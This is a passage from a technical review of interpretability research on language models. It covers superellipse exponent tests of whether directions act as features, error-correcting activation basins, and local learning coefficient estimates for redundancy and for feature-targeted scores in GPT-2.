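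The intervals come from resampling directions instead of pairs. This is the right choice, since only 33 directions supply all 318 contrastive pairs.

The contrastive directions differ clearly from all three controls, and the SAE directions differ less clearly. The evidence for MELBO is weak because its mean exceeds that of the random differences by 0.16, only about one and a half standard errors if we treat the published intervals as symmetric.

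The SAE result is compatible with *Finding features in transformers*, in which SAE directions broke the plateau about as late as random ones. The exponent doesn't measure how sensitive each direction is, so two directions can both be as insensitive as random ones and still have a mixture that is even less sensitive. Also, the earlier test mainly used the SAE directions most active on the particular prompt, while the later one used the small and unusual part of the dictionary that is most active across all the snippets.

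That earlier test also used a stronger baseline than directions drawn uniformly at random: differences between the activation vectors of unrelated web texts. Contrastive directions for gender, natural language and programming language still left the plateau at much smaller angles than this baseline, which makes it less likely that variance explains their sensitivity. However, each push started from prompts of one class and moved towards the other, for instance from English towards Mandarin. This replaced one real property with another, which can cause an early response by itself.

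### Turning the directions away from the features

If the exponent reflects how well a direction matches a feature, it should fall as the direction turns away from the feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the direction from each of 40 contrastive pairs step by step towards a random direction, using four random targets per pair. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0.

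They also varied nearly every choice in the set-up for the contrastive directions. They added the push instead of rotating, intervened at layers 5, 10 and 20, measured at earlier layers, and replaced the distance with cosine distance or KL divergence. They halved and doubled the threshold, changed the token position, and took the starting texts from English Wikipedia, Chinese Wikipedia and code. The exponents were also above 2 in five other models, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. Across all these variations, the mean exponents were between 2.24 and 2.63 and the medians between 2.11 and 2.50.

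The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one model or an arbitrary setting. The comparison with controls is less complete, because the published variations cover only contrastive directions. In Gemma the controls were 2.03 to 2.05, so a slight upward bias in the method can't explain the contrastive result there. Controls in the other five models would show whether the same is true of them.

### A check with known features

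Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried the method on the noise-removing network with random weights, whose features they knew. They gave it 1,024 neurons and 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features. The exponent for true features was between 3 and 3.4, and was highest with 16,384 features. It fell to 2 as they turned the directions away from true features and towards random ones.

For directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features, the exponent had already fallen to between 2.3 and 2.6. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim conclude that the 2.3 they typically find in language models is probably a lower bound, because their candidate directions must be imperfect. The argument is reasonable, but it works only if the candidates approximate features. A measured exponent of 2.3 could come from directions slightly misaligned with features whose exponent is 3, or from directions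 perfectly aligned with features whose exponent is 2.3.

The check confirms that the method detects error correction when a network has it. It is weaker evidence about language models, because this network has a single hidden layer, on-or-off features and an activation function that is nearly flat around zero. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim attach little importance to the exact values.

### How strong a threshold is this?

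An exponent of 2.4 is much closer to no selectivity than to sharp, independent thresholds. To have the same effect, a push along a mixture of two features has to be only 6 percent longer than a push along one feature, compared with 41 percent for sharp thresholds. A preference this weak may not protect a network from interference.

The fitting procedure assumes that only the two chosen features contribute to the response, because every other feature overlaps very little with the push. But there may be so many other features that their small contributions add up. Suppose Gemma-2-9B has 100,000 equally important features in random directions in its 3,584 dimensions. If p were really 2.4, a push along one feature would produce about 6.4 times as much response through the other 99,999 features as through the feature itself. A push along an equal mixture of two features would then need to be only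 0.7 percent longer to produce the same response, and the fitted exponent would be about 2.04 instead of 2.4.

With a true exponent of 3, the other features would contribute only about 0.74 times as much as the feature itself. A mixture would need to be 6 percent longer, and the fitted exponent would be about 2.4. With these invented numbers, the measured value would imply a true exponent near 3 even if the contrastive directions matched the features perfectly. Alternatively, far fewer features affect the response, in which case the network may not be in heavy superposition. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

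The argument about dimensions is also inconclusive. A quadratic response can't single out more directions than there are dimensions, but the experiment tested only 33 contrastive directions rather than thousands. A network with one feature per dimension and a threshold on each would also have an exponent above 2, so the result supports thresholds, or something similar, more directly than it supports superposition.

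### When two effects partly cancel

A linear network can also produce an exponent above 2 for a particular pair of directions. Suppose pushes along f and g move a late layer equally far, but in directions with a cosine similarity of −0.11. Their effects partly cancel, so a mixture of the two must be 6 percent longer to move the layer as far. The fit would then give an exponent of about 2.4, even though the network has no threshold. The curve differs from a true superellipse by only about 1 percent, so the good fits don't rule out this explanation.

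Reversing one of the directions would distinguish between the two explanations. If the effects of f and g partly cancel, those of f and −g reinforce each other, so a mixture of f and −g needs a shorter push than either direction alone. If each feature has a threshold, both mixtures should be less sensitive than the single directions. The published procedure varied φ only between 0 and 90 degrees, so it tested only one choice of signs for each pair.

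Cancellation probably isn't the main cause of the contrastive result. For a concept such as gender, the choice between male-to-female and female-to-male is arbitrary, so we have no obvious reason to expect effects to cancel more often than they reinforce each other. The language and code directions all lead away from English, which would tend to make their effects reinforce each other and lower the exponent.

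Cancellation can still distort the averages. A similarity of −0.2 gives an exponent of 2.95 and a similarity of +0.2 gives 1.58, so an even mix of such pairs would have a mean exponent of about 2.27 even in an entirely linear network. Cancellation distorts the medians less, and the contrastive median of 2.30 is well above the control medians.

### Searching for features with the exponent

Measuring the exponent requires only a pair of directions and some ordinary text, with no labels. *Finding features in transformers* had raised the hope that a perturbation test could find features automatically, by searching for directions that pass it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest possible exponent, but the ones they found didn't otherwise behave like features. They tentatively concluded that an exponent above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient.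 They have not published the details of these experiments.

Cancellation is one possible reason for the failure. In a linear network, if the effects of two directions have a cosine similarity of −0.5, an equal mixture must be √2 times as long as a push along either direction alone to have the same effect size. An infinite exponent would predict the same ratio, so a search for high exponents could find pairs with opposing effects instead of pairs of features. Testing both signs would remove these pairs, though other false positives might remain.

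The failure somewhat weakens the main result, because a high exponent is weaker evidence that contrastive directions are features if many directions that are not features also have high exponents. The controls show that such directions are rare among random ones, but contrastive directions are not chosen at random.

### A second method gives a different answer

In a follow-up, Ferreira da Silva reported that he and Heimersheim had applied the test to directions from Anthropic's J-lens, as the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had suggested. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes the J-lens as applying the Jacobian to a middle layer's activations, then applying the model's final normalisation and converting the result into logits. This gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction in the middle layer.

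They tested Qwen3.6-27B at layer 36 of 64. They selected 100 pairs of directions with low overlap from 1,200 single-token Chinese words. Only one English pair had an overlap below 0.1, so they relaxed the limit to 0.25. The J-lens directions did not test as features, but contrastive directions in the same model did.

Ferreira da Silva concluded that, if the exponent is reliable, the J-lens doesn't find the directions that the model's error correction favours. But the J-lens seems to work well in other respects, so the result also made him less confident in the exponent.

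Both methods might be right about different things, because a direction built from a word's logit may blend the many features that can make that word more likely. Such a blend can be useful for reading a model's likely next words and still have an exponent near 2. To test this, researchers could apply the J-lens to the noise-removing network and compare the resulting directions with the known features.

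### Basins instead of features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus might come from a return to a curved surface or from learned robustness, perhaps as broad basins of attraction around familiar activation vectors. They argue that, whatever the cause, the exponent would show that the network responds differently to certain directions.

The idea of basins has since gained some support. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activation vectors around circles, keeping the vectors' length constant, and measured how fast the output of several later layers changed. A basin is a stretch of the circle where the output changes slowly, so the layers squeeze nearby vectors together. In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, two real activation vectors usually lay in separate basins, with a stretch between them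 where the output changed quickly. Artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real ones generally shared one basin.

They also found signs that later layers correct unusual vectors. Real activation vectors tend to grow longer from layer to layer, but artificial ones with matched statistics often shrank at first. After more layers, their growth approached that of real vectors.

Some concept directions crossed two basins. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activation vectors from refusals lay in one basin and those from compliant answers in another. Moving only the activation vector of a response's first token into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. Separately, Finlayson and colleagues steered English text towards Chinese, setting the strength for each token so that its vector landed in the middle of the next basin. On general web text, the model then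 chose non-Chinese tokens 6.6 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent with the best fixed strength.

An on-or-off feature with a threshold would produce two basins along one direction, since the output hardly changes on either side of the threshold and changes quickly near it. Basins and feature-specific error correction may therefore be two descriptions of one mechanism. But basins could also separate whole categories of text without a threshold for each feature. Finlayson and colleagues cite the exponent test but did not compare features with mixtures, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

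In their map of three languages, English occupies one large region, and Chinese and Greek share the space on the other side, with borders in the shape of a T. Suppose the border with English is straight and equally far away along the Chinese and Greek directions. An equal mixture of the two directions then reaches it at 0.71 times that distance, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. So basins alone don't guarantee an exponent above 2. The borders must also face the individual directions, like the sides of a box. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's limit on overlap removed many pairs of natural languages, so their average may largely leave out cases like this one.

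### Which accounts the exponent excludes

Uneven variance can't explain the result by itself. PCA directions have the highest variance, and random differences inherit the variance of real activation vectors, yet both have exponents close to 2. A constant linear gain is also an unlikely explanation, because it gives an exponent above 2 only for pairs whose effects happen to cancel.

The simplest version of the curved-surface account doesn't fit the results either. If the surface runs along both the wealth direction and the gender direction, it should also run along their mixture, and the mixture should be about as sensitive as either one. It's possible that the surface avoids the mixture, but this seems unlikely because text about poor women is common. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim are more cautious and consider a curved surface broadly consistent with their results.

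Several explanations remain for why training produced a nonlinear response that favours particular directions, and the exponent can't distinguish between them. Later layers could apply thresholds to individual features to remove interference, as the error-correction account holds. They could also apply similar thresholds in a network without superposition. Or training could have made the model robust to small changes while placing the borders between different answers along the directions of familiar concepts.

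Mixing more features would at least make the effect easier to measure. If we ignore interference and p is 2.4, an equal mixture of ten features needs to be 21 percent longer than a single feature, compared with 6 percent for a mixture of two.

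## What the learning coefficient says about redundancy and features

Training might also favour redundant solutions because they take up more of the space of possible parameters. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this advantage. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose parameters can change without affecting their predictions. In 2024 two researchers also used the LLC to score single directions in GPT-2, and directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scored much higher than random ones.

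### Four small losses

Take a trained network at a minimum of its loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings that raise the loss by less than ε. This volume shrinks as ε shrinks, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defines the LLC by how fast:

V(ε) ~ ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC. The multiplicity m, a whole number, adds a logarithmic factor that matters much less than λ once ε is tiny. When λ is lower, more of the volume remains as the limit on the loss tightens, and researchers call the network more degenerate.

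Suppose a network has one or two parameters, a and b, which are zero after training and can range from −1 to 1.

- If the loss is a², then a has to stay between −√ε and √ε. The volume is 2√ε, so λ = 1/2.
- If the loss is a² + b², the network needs both parts. The good settings form a disc with an area of πε, so λ = 1.
- If the loss is a²b², the two parts back each other up. While b is zero, a can take any value without raising the loss, and the same holds the other way round. The good settings form a cross with an area of 4√ε·(1 + ½·ln(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.
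- If the loss is a⁴, the basin is flatter and small errors in a do less damage. The volume is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

| Loss | Share of settings with a loss below 0.01 | Share with a loss below 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 10% | 1% | 1/2 |
| a² + b² | 0.8% | 0.008% | 1 |
| a²b² | 33% | 5.6% | 1/2 |
| a⁴ | 32% | 10% | 1/4 |

If the loss curves upwards in every parameter direction, as in the first two losses, λ is half the number of parameters, which is why people call 2λ an effective parameter count. Counting the directions in which the loss curves upwards gives 2λ in such cases, but not for a²b² and a⁴, which have no curvature at zero. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the cross. The loss stays at zero along either arm but rises when a and b both move away from zero, so the effective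 parameter count is 1, whereas counting curved directions gives 0.

### Backups and idle parts

When one part of a network is a backup for another, λ is half what it would be if the network needed both. This also holds for larger parts. If a part with 100 parameters has λ = 50, two such parts have λ = 100 when the network needs both and λ = 50 when either one is enough.

However, a network could also leave the second part idle. Its loss would then be a², whatever the value of b, and λ would again be 1/2. Only the logarithmic factor favours the backup. With a tolerated loss of 0.0001, 5.6 percent of settings work when the second part is a backup, compared with 1 percent when it is idle. Volume is therefore a good reason to expect a network not to depend on both parts, but only a weak reason to expect it to turn a spare part into a backup.

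A low λ also doesn't show that a network can survive damage. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of the loss (a + b)², where a and b are the contributions of two parts. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so λ is 1/2, but ablating either part would ruin the output. A network can have the same λ whether it has a backup, an idle part or two parts that share one job.

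λ is also lower when later layers shrink small errors more than large ones. Suppose an error a in a weight shifts a readout by a, and the loss is the square of the output error. If later layers pass the shift on unchanged, the loss is a². If they shrink it so that the output error is only a², the loss becomes a⁴ and λ falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

Shrinking every shift by the same proportion does not change λ. If later layers reduce all shifts to a tenth, the loss is a²/100 and ten times as many settings stay below a given small loss, but the exponent λ is still 1/2.

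This connects the LLC to activation plateaus. Ji and colleagues explain that changing a component's weights affects the rest of the network only through the component's output. So a network that tolerates small pushes to its activation vectors should also tolerate small changes to the weights that produce them.

### From volume to training

The argument that training favours low λ comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every parameter setting and updates all of them on the data. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, use Watanabe's formula to compare regions of parameter space after n examples. The probability of a region is proportional to e^(−F), where

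F ≈ n·L + λ·ln n

and L is the lowest loss in the region. Suppose two solutions have the same loss but their coefficients differ by 1/2. After a million examples, the solution with the lower λ has about √1,000,000 = 1,000 times the probability, if we ignore constants.

A lower λ can outweigh a slightly higher loss until there are enough examples. If the more degenerate solution has a loss that is 0.001 higher, the penalty after 1,000 examples is 1, while the advantage from its lower λ is 3.5. After 10,000 examples, the penalty is 10 and the advantage is 4.6, so the solution with the lower loss is favored.

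Gradient descent starts at one random point and follows the slope of the loss until training stops, without comparing the volumes of different regions as a Bayesian learner would. Bushnaq and colleagues describe singular learning theory as a theory of Bayesian learners, and the formula for F is proved only for such learners. Gradient descent may still end up in large regions more often, since there are more ways to enter them by chance and fewer ways for noisy steps to leave them. This is plausible but needs its own evidence.

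The small trained networks provide a little evidence on this. Gradient descent produced spread codes under the fourth-power loss but not under squared error, so any preference it had for large regions was not enough on its own to produce them.

### Where a network's spare freedom comes from

Bushnaq and colleagues identify three features of a network's internal structure that leave its parameters free to change.

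A layer's activations may depend on one another. If two neurons always have the same value x, a neuron in the next layer receives w₁x + w₂x from them, so only the sum of the two weights matters. Each such dependence frees one parameter for each neuron in the next layer, so this duplicate frees 3,072 parameters if the next layer has 3,072 neurons.

Some direction in a layer's output may also have no effect on later layers. The weights that write to this direction can then change, at least slightly, without affecting the network's output.

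Finally, several ReLU neurons may switch on and off for exactly the same inputs. Such a group acts like a single linear map, so its computation can be divided among the neurons in different ways. A group of s neurons has up to s² free parameters, compared with s if each neuron switches independently. Similarly, two attention heads in the same layer that always attend to the same positions add as many as 2d² free parameters, where d is the size of each head. In GPT-2 small, d is 64, so the maximum is 8,192.

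Readable copies and duplicate heads therefore make a network more degenerate than it would be if each part did a different job. But a neuron that never switches on leaves at least as much freedom as a duplicate, because all its incoming and outgoing weights can change freely. The volume argument therefore explains why a large network might not use its full capacity, but not why it would fill the rest with copies.

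Superposition may even reduce this freedom, because a network that uses every available direction to represent features has fewer dependencies between its activations and fewer directions that have no effect on later layers.

Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that, other things being equal, networks made of separate modules have lower coefficients. If two modules don't interact, changing one along its free directions leaves the other's free directions intact. Connections between the modules can remove some of this freedom, and many weak connections add up. By their rough formula, if the tolerated loss is 0.0001, two connections of strength 0.05 constrain the network as much as one of 0.25, while connections weaker than 0.01 hardly count. Features in superposition interact through many small connections, so how much they reduce the volume of low-loss parameters would depend on whether their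 interference stays below the tolerated error. The argument covers only the parameters inside each module, and they say they can't be confident that modular networks have lower coefficients overall.

They also propose two changes that make the LLC more useful for studying a network's mechanism. One is to replace the ordinary training loss, which is the same for two networks that make different mistakes equally often. They use a behavioural loss instead, the average squared difference between the outputs of the changed network and the original. The original network is always at a minimum of this loss, even if its training stopped early.

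The other change is to measure λ at a chosen level of loss instead of letting ε go to zero. For example, if the loss is 0.01w² + w⁴, λ is about 1/4 at losses well above 0.0002, where the second term dominates, and about 1/2 at losses well below that, where the first term dominates. A network that suppresses most of a small error but lets a trace through has a loss of this shape. The standard LLC would reflect only the trace, so it could miss error correction that works well in practice. Nobody has a general rule for choosing the level of loss.

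### Programs that correct errors

Murfet and Troiani proved a direct link between error correction and λ, but for computer programs, not neural networks. Their programs are Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that follow a table of rules. A second machine carries out the rules, and each time it reads an entry in the table, it may get a wrong value with some small probability. These probabilities are the parameters, and an ordinary program is the point where they are all zero.

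An error syndrome is a record of which readings went wrong in one run of a program. Murfet and Troiani show that counts of the syndromes that change the program's answer determine the shape of the loss around the program. If no single error can change the answer, the loss has no a² terms and starts with terms such as a²b² or a⁴.

If a program gives the right answer despite any C errors, out of d kinds of error that the researchers allow, then

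λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

With C = 0, the bound is the ordinary limit of d/2. If the program can correct any single error, the bound is half that. This agrees with the small losses above. Suppose a program has two parts that fail with probabilities a and b, and its answer is wrong only if both fail. Its answer is then wrong with probability ab, and the loss behaves like the square of this, a²b². The bound gives 2/(2·2) = 1/2, which is the correct learning coefficient.

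Now suppose three parts vote on the answer and the majority wins. Their failure probabilities are a, b and c, so the probability of a wrong answer is about ab + ac + bc. This gives λ = 3/4, half of what it would be if the program needed all three parts (3/2). But if the program used one part and left the other two idle, λ would be only 1/2, so a Bayesian learner would prefer that program to the one with majority voting. Murfet and Troiani say more generally that using spare rules for error correction can affect λ, and that whether it lowers λ depends on which errors one allows.

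One worked example is a small program that accepts a string if it contains the letter A. The program has 30 kinds of possible error. In two-step runs on the six strings of one or two letters made from A and B, 24 of the 30 errors never changed the answer when they occurred alone. Two combinations of the remaining six errors also cancelled out, which left only four directions in which the loss curved.

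The program has no mechanism designed to correct errors. Many of the 24 errors are harmless because they affect rules that these short runs never use, such as what to do in the accepting state on a blank square. Others are harmless only on their own. For example, if the program reads an A and wrongly replaces it with a B, the answer is still right because it has already switched to accepting. But if it also misreads the rule for seeing a B in the accepting state, it rejects the string. In this example, unused rules lower λ just as error correction would.

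Murfet and Troiani also limit the theorem to certain kinds of error, because a program can't correct an error in the last step if every kind is possible. The geometry also depends on how the second machine reads and executes the table, and they do not claim that their choice is the only natural one. They suggest that a neural network's internal structure may also show up in the geometry of its loss, but the theorem doesn't cover neural networks.

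### Scoring directions in GPT-2

In July 2024, Lidor Banuel Dabbah and Aviel Boag proposed that a true feature should be the output of a specific computation in the earlier layers, and that the LLC could measure how many parameters that computation effectively uses. They called this measure a feature-targeted LLC and tested two versions of it.

The functional version treats the feature's readout as the network's output. Its loss is the average squared change in the readout on the same text when the parameters change. The LLC of this loss measures how tightly the readout constrains the parameters that produce it. The researchers set readouts below one standard deviation to zero.

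The behavioural version measures how much changing the parameters affects the model's predictions through that one feature. The researchers run the model with changed parameters and record the feature's readout. They then run the original model, replace its readout with the recorded one, and use the KL divergence from the original predictions as the loss.

They computed both scores for 500 SAE directions and 500 random directions in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, all of length 1, on 213 pieces of text of 32 tokens each. For comparison, they also ablated each direction and measured the effect on the predictions only where the direction was most active. The last column of the table gives the error rate of the best single cut-off for separating SAE directions from random ones.

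| Measure | SAE directions (mean) | Random directions (mean) | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional LLC | 60.67 | 21.90 | 0.4% |
| Behavioural LLC | 52.74 | 47.80 | 8.5% |
| KL divergence after setting the readout to its average, 16 most active texts | – | – | 1% |

The functional score misclassified 4 of the 1,000 directions, and the ablation measure misclassified 10. This difference is too small to show that either is better, but ablation is much simpler.

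The functional score depends only on the layers before the feature, while the ablation effect depends on the layers after it. The two were still correlated, at 0.47 among SAE directions and 0.38 among random ones. Among the random directions, most of the correlation came from those with scores typical of SAE directions, and there was almost none among those with below-median scores.

Banuel Dabbah and Boag offer two explanations for the correlation, which could both be true. SAE directions may be imperfect copies of true features, in which case the better copies would score higher on both measures. Or the model may use more of its parameters for features that matter more for its predictions. A small network with known features could help separate these explanations, because its feature directions would be exact and any remaining correlation could not come from imperfect copies.

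### Should a random direction score lower?

Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that one could just as well expect the opposite result. A random direction mixes many features from different circuits, so breaking any of those circuits changes the direction's readout, whereas a single feature's readout depends on only one circuit.

Simple loss functions illustrate his argument. Suppose one feature depends on parameter a, another depends on b, and the two are active on unrelated inputs. Reading out only the first feature gives a loss like a², and reading out only the second gives a loss like b², each with λ = 1/2. Reading out an equal mixture of the two produces errors if either parameter is wrong, so the loss is like a² + b², with λ = 1.

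Banuel Dabbah and Boag replied that they had not known which result to expect. They had considered a second possibility, that every direction picks up some background influence from features that correlate with it, and a true feature also has a dedicated circuit. They take their results as some evidence for this picture. They also noted that layer 9 is close to the end of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, so earlier layers might give different scores.

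The way researchers estimate the LLC makes Bushnaq's objection harder to answer. They can't compute the volume directly, so they let the parameters wander near their trained values by taking noisy gradient steps, with an extra force pulling them back. They then multiply the average rise in the loss by a constant. Ji and colleagues show that if the loss is quadratic, the estimate is the sum of

½ · s/(1 + s)

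over all directions in parameter space, where s is the curvature in that direction multiplied by a constant that depends on the settings. A direction with strong curvature adds about 1/2, as it should, but one with weak curvature adds only about s/2.

Suppose a feature depends on one parameter with s = 1, which adds 0.25 to its score. If a mixture of 100 such features has the same total curvature spread over 100 parameters, each with s = 0.01, those parameters add 0.495 in total. Spreading the same curvature over more parameters can only raise the score. Random directions scored lower, so their readouts must have responded less overall to changes in the parameters.

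A dedicated circuit for each SAE direction could produce that result, but so could the uneven variance that makes random directions a weak baseline. A readout that varies less will probably also change less under perturbations to earlier layers, even if every direction has length 1. Other readers suggested using combinations of SAE directions, or directions towards other real activation vectors, as the baseline instead. If an average of several SAE directions scored as high as a single one, the score would reflect the part of the space where SAE directions lie, not the individual features.

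### High scores for features in a redundant network

High functional scores are consistent with the idea that redundant networks have a low LLC. The LLC counts the parameter changes that affect a network's final output, while the functional score counts those that affect one readout, whether or not the output depends on that readout.

Suppose a network has two copies of a feature, with errors a and b, and either copy is enough. The network's loss is a²b², so its λ is 1/2. The functional loss is a² for the first copy and b² for the second, so each copy has a functional score of 1/2, and the scores add up to twice the network's λ. With ten copies, the scores would add up to 5 and the network's λ would still be 1/2. If later layers don't use a feature at all, its functional score could be high even though it adds nothing to the network's λ.

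The behavioural score depends on later layers, but measuring it replaces only one readout at a time. If a backup takes over, or if a threshold removes the change, the behavioural loss stays small and the score should be low. The behavioural scores of 52.74 and 47.80 are much closer together than the functional scores, so whatever distinguishes SAE directions shows up more clearly in how the model computes them than in how it uses them. The absolute numbers are not very informative, though, because the two versions use different losses and the researchers tuned the estimator separately for each.

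### How far to trust the estimates

Bushnaq also doubted the estimates themselves. When he had last looked at such methods, some of their results were clearly wrong, although they seemed to rank networks correctly in a few tests. He suggested trying the method on small networks where one can work out the right answer by hand, and comparing its estimates with a simple count of directions without curvature. Banuel Dabbah and Boag agreed the comparison was a good idea.

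They had chosen the estimator's settings by trying 32 combinations for each version and picking those that gave smooth-looking curves. The functional version often failed because its gradients exploded, so they replaced the loss L with log(1 + L). This doesn't change the true LLC, because log(1 + L) is almost equal to L when L is small. But that also means the replacement could only have helped if the parameters had moved far enough for L to become large, where the volume law may not hold.

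Researchers have since tested the estimators on deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and whose LLC is known exactly. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested networks with up to about 100 million parameters and found that methods that adapt the step size to each parameter were the most accurate. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports a similar advantage and uses the known values to choose the settings. Choosing settings this way is better than judging by the look of a curve, but settings that work for a linear network may not suit a transformer. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) still relies mainly on whether the loss levels off without large spikes and whether independent runs agree. It leaves the reliability of this procedure as an open problem.

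A run can look stable even after it has left the region where the model's predictions are preserved. Ji and colleagues checked how far the parameters move during runs on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. Their test data were strings of nested brackets, in which the model has to predict the next closing bracket. With standard settings, the weights moved by about three times their typical size, and none of 48 runs stayed in the region. Most of the resulting estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC, because the noisy steps had in effect trained the model further on the test data and lowered its loss below the starting value.

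That failure can't affect the feature-targeted scores, because their losses are already at a minimum, but the parameters could still have moved too far. A stronger pull towards the trained values doesn't prevent this without creating another problem, since a pull strong enough to keep the parameters in the right region leaves the loss with almost no influence on where they go.

Ji and colleagues instead restricted the parameters to the region where predictions hardly change, and examined each attention head and MLP layer separately. In this region the loss was almost perfectly quadratic, and in a typical case terms like a⁴ accounted for 0.03 percent of the estimate. If later layers removed small errors completely, the loss should have started out much flatter than a quadratic. The result is compatible with weaker correction that shrinks all small errors by a similar proportion, which would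 not change λ.

At the settings used to compare components, the estimate also ranked them almost exactly as their total curvature did, with a correlation of 0.997, so it added very little to a much simpler measure. The estimate's correlation with the effect of ablating each component was 0.64 on the bracket strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

They also tested a redundant group, the eight attention heads in the first layer. Ablating them together did far more damage than the sum of the eight separate ablations. During training, changes in the heads' combined curvature had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of the separate ablation effects, but only 0.03 with changes in the joint effect. The LLC estimate for the whole group was 5.8 percent lower than the sum of the estimates for the single heads. If each head had been a full backup for the others, as in the loss a²b²,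 the group's true LLC would have been about an eighth of the sum. Either the heads only partly replace one another, or estimates made so close to the trained weights miss most of the redundancy that ablation reveals.
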